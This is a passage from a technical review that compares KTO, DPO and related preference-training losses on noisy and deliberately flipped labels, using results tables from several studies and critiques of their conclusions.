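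The result fits Ethayarajh and colleagues' advice to prefer DPO when labels are clean. However, Vo and colleagues used a batch size of one, and KTO's usual estimate of the reference point needs at least two examples. With one example, the "mismatched" response would be the response itself. Its score relative to the reference point would be zero whenever its log-ratio was positive, so KTO would lose much of its ability to weight examples differently.

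### Natural noise: rejected answers that are not bad

UltraFeedback contains four responses to each prompt. A common way to build pairs is to use the highest-scoring response as the good example and one of the other three, chosen at random, as the bad one. If several responses are good, the bad example may contain no real error. *SeaPO* (Rao, Liao and colleagues, 2025) argues that this makes preference training harder, and replaces the bad examples with more clearly wrong ones. The model to be trained creates these by rewriting the good examples to include factual errors, faulty logic or invented details.

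The rewriting seems to work. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the bad examples for factual or calculation errors, it found 12,367 in the original data and 43,577 after the rewriting. The table gives the average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming, knowledge and truthfulness.

| Bad examples | Before training | DPO | KTO | KTO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original UltraFeedback | 64.3 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 0.9 |
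| With injected errors | 64.3 | 69.4 | 70.2 | 0.8 |

Improving the examples raised the scores of both objectives by more than four points, about five times the difference between the two. KTO's lead stayed the same, so the results don't support Rao and colleagues' conclusion that KTO is less sensitive to the quality of the examples. If KTO led on the original data because it tolerates misleading examples, its lead should have shrunk when the examples improved.

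The average can also mislead because it combines large gains and losses on individual benchmarks. On the original data, KTO raised the two truthfulness scores by 8.6 and 6.0 points but lowered BBH by 8.1. GSM8K rose by only 0.9 points, from 72.5 to 73.4, so KTO did not repeat its large mathematical gain on Zephyr-β-SFT, although the Qwen model started from a much higher score. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, KTO on the original data lowered the overall average from 49.1 to 48.1.

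### What happens when researchers flip labels

The experiments with natural noise cannot separate the effect of wrong labels from that of a dataset's other peculiarities. Researchers can isolate the effect of wrong labels by flipping a known share of them and measuring how much each method's performance drops, as they have done repeatedly for DPO and its pairwise variants.

*TUR-DPO* (2026) proposes a version of DPO that gives less weight to uncertain pairs and tests it on GSM8K. Cho and colleagues ran their flip test with Qwen2.5-1.5B on the 80-prompt Vicuna set, using DPO trained on clean labels as the opponent. The table gives win rates in percent.

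| Test | Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | DPO | 58.7 | 56.2 | 47.6 | 42.1 |
| GSM8K | TUR-DPO | 62.8 | 60.9 | 55.9 | 51.3 |
| Vicuna | Dr. DPO | 53.1 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| Vicuna | ROPO | 58.8 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| Vicuna | PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

DPO lost 16.6 points on GSM8K as the flip rate rose to 30 percent, while TUR-DPO lost 11.5. This widened TUR-DPO's lead from 4.1 to 9.2 points, so a little over half of the final lead comes from its greater robustness to flips. The standard error on Vicuna is about 5.5 points, which explains how ROPO and PLC-DPO could seem to improve at a flip rate of 20 percent. Dr. DPO's decline of 19 points is still much larger than theirs.

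In *TLRS-DPO*, Ji and Wan (2026) tested how flipping 20 percent of the labels affects win rate on AlpacaEval 2. DPO's win rate fell by 8.7 percent. The win rates of TIS-DPO and T-REG, two earlier methods that weight or reward individual tokens, fell by 5.4 and 4.1 percent, and that of the new method, TLRS-DPO, fell by 2.9 percent. TLRS-DPO adds a penalty on tokens in the rejected response whose log-ratios are unusually high. It is unclear why this would help with flipped labels, since the rejected response is then the better one and the penalty works against it. Ji and Wan suggest that the method overfits less to bad labels because the penalty affects only a few tokens, but DPO's ordinary loss still acts on the whole response.

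More training can matter as much as clean labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on UltraFeedback and measured win rates against a model trained with DPO for two passes over clean labels. Between no flipped labels and the highest flip rate, DPO's win rate fell from 50.0 to 34.5 percent with two passes and from 37.8 to 26.4 percent with one. The second pass helped at every flip rate, although it gave the model another chance to memorise the wrong labels.

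After one pass in the same experiment, PLC-DPO beat DPO by 10.7 points on the original labels and by 6.2 points at the highest flip rate. Because its advantage was larger without flips, its lead on the noisy labels is not enough to show that it is more robust to noise.

### The missing tests

Cho and colleagues include KTO as a baseline in their main comparison but not in their flip test. The tests in *TUR-DPO* and *TLRS-DPO* don't include it either. A controlled comparison of KTO and DPO on flipped labels would be easy to run, but the argument that KTO is robust still relies mainly on its bounded gradient and its results with ordinary data.

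The claim has nevertheless become standard advice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends KTO for noisy labels because it is "more robust than DPO to noise". The guide also recommends IPO, saying that a mislabelled pair has bounded influence. This is wrong because the gradient of IPO's squared loss grows with the error.

The closest evidence comes from pairwise losses similar in shape to KTO's, and it is mixed. In Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, the sigmoid loss beat DPO on flipped labels, but it also had a smaller lead without flips. In Cho and colleagues' test, ROPO, which combines a partly sigmoid loss with filtering of suspicious pairs, held up well, but Dr. DPO did not.

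Dr. DPO did worse still when the flips followed a pattern. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic HH and used response length to choose which pairs to flip, so that the corrupted labels favoured shorter responses. At flip rates of 20 percent and above, Dr. DPO ranked responses less accurately than plain DPO. A plausible reason is that the policy learned the length pattern and then treated the correct labels that contradicted it as errors. KTO also ignores examples that strongly contradict what the policy has learned, so it may have the same weakness.

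Nobody seems to have published a test of f-DPO or χPO with flipped labels either. Both keep DPO's outer loss, so apart from χPO's clipping, there is no theoretical reason to expect much protection against flipped labels.

A useful experiment would tune the learning rate and beta separately for each loss, then compare each loss's result on corrupted labels with its own result on clean labels. For KTO, it would test both reversed pairs and individually flipped labels. Reversing a pair flips one good label and one bad label together, so their balance doesn't change. KTO was designed to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, which can be wrong independently and more often in one direction than the other. A test on reversed pairs alone would miss these errors, which matter most for that kind of data.

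### A recent choice in practice

The 2024 results come from models of at most 30 billion parameters, scored by judge models that are now several generations old. They are still useful evidence about the losses, but they are a poor guide to which loss will work best in a current training pipeline, where preference training is often one of several stages.

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared KTO with DPO while training Bathys, a pair of open models that search the web over many steps to answer difficult questions. They trained the 9- and 27-billion-parameter versions in three stages: supervised fine-tuning, KTO, and online reinforcement learning. They also trained a DPO model on the same pool of examples, found the KTO checkpoint stronger and more stable, and used it to start the third stage.

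The feedback suits labeling each search separately. A desirable example is a complete search whose evidence supports the final answer. An undesirable one may have a wrong answer, run out of time, misuse a tool or continue searching after finding enough evidence. Many such failures have no obvious successful search to pair with, so for DPO the researchers had to pair successful searches with representative failures. They therefore say they compared two training recipes, not just the losses. The finished 27-billion-parameter model answered 80.5 percent of questions correctly on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, but this score also reflects the reinforcement learning, so it can't be credited to KTO.

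They trained KTO with a beta of 0.1, equal weights for the two labels and a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, a tenth of what Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend. The length of the searches, which can reach 128,000 tokens including web pages, may be one reason for caution. If the model writes 50,000 of those tokens and their log-ratios average 0.001, they sum to 50. With the reference point at zero, KTO's gradient weight then falls to about 3 percent of its maximum.

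Across these studies, the learning rate does not predict whether KTO or DPO performs better. KTO outperformed DPO at $5\times10^{-7}$ in the Bathys experiments and at $5\times10^{-6}$ in Rao and colleagues' experiments, but did worse at $10^{-6}$ on Anthropic HH in Jung and colleagues' work and at $2\times10^{-5}$ in the translation experiment. The models, data and tasks also differed, and any of these could easily affect the results more than the choice of loss.

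### Results side by side

The table includes two comparisons from earlier sections, by Jung and colleagues and by Haldar and colleagues. The last column shows whether KTO or DPO did better and also covers the f-divergence losses where they were tested.

| Study | Models | Training data | Measure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Pythia and Llama, 1.4 to 30 billion parameters | Three human-feedback datasets | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | Level after supervised fine-tuning; KTO on Llama without it |
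| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Zephyr-β-SFT | UltraFeedback | GSM8K and BBH | KTO, by 13.5 and 8.5 points |
| Ethayarajh and colleagues | Llama-7B | 90% of desirable examples removed for KTO only | Win rate, GPT-4 as judge | KTO |
| Meng and colleagues, with f-PO added by Han and colleagues | Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B | UltraFeedback, or data made for the model | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | DPO over KTO in all four settings; f-PO with SimPO's score over both |
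| Jung and colleagues | Two models | Anthropic HH | Win rate | DPO |
| *RePO* | Four settings | Preference pairs | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | DPO in all four |
| *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* | Four instruction-tuned models | Preference pairs | MT-Bench | DPO on two, level on two |
| Rao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | UltraFeedback, with and without injected errors | Average of seven scores | KTO, by less than 1 point |
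| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (two sizes) and Phi-2 | UltraFeedback | Win rate, reward model as judge | Level on Qwen2.5, KTO on Phi-2 |
| Haldar and colleagues | Qwen2.5 (two sizes) | Compliance–refusal data | Safety robustness score | KTO over DPO; plain divergence losses over both |
| Vo and colleagues | T5-small | Translations and weakened versions | BLEU-4 and other translation measures | DPO, slightly |
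| Chen and colleagues | Bathys, 9 and 27 billion parameters | Successful and failed web searches | Quality of the checkpoint for search | KTO |
| No test found | KTO, f-DPO or χPO against DPO | Deliberately flipped labels | Decline from the clean result | Unknown |
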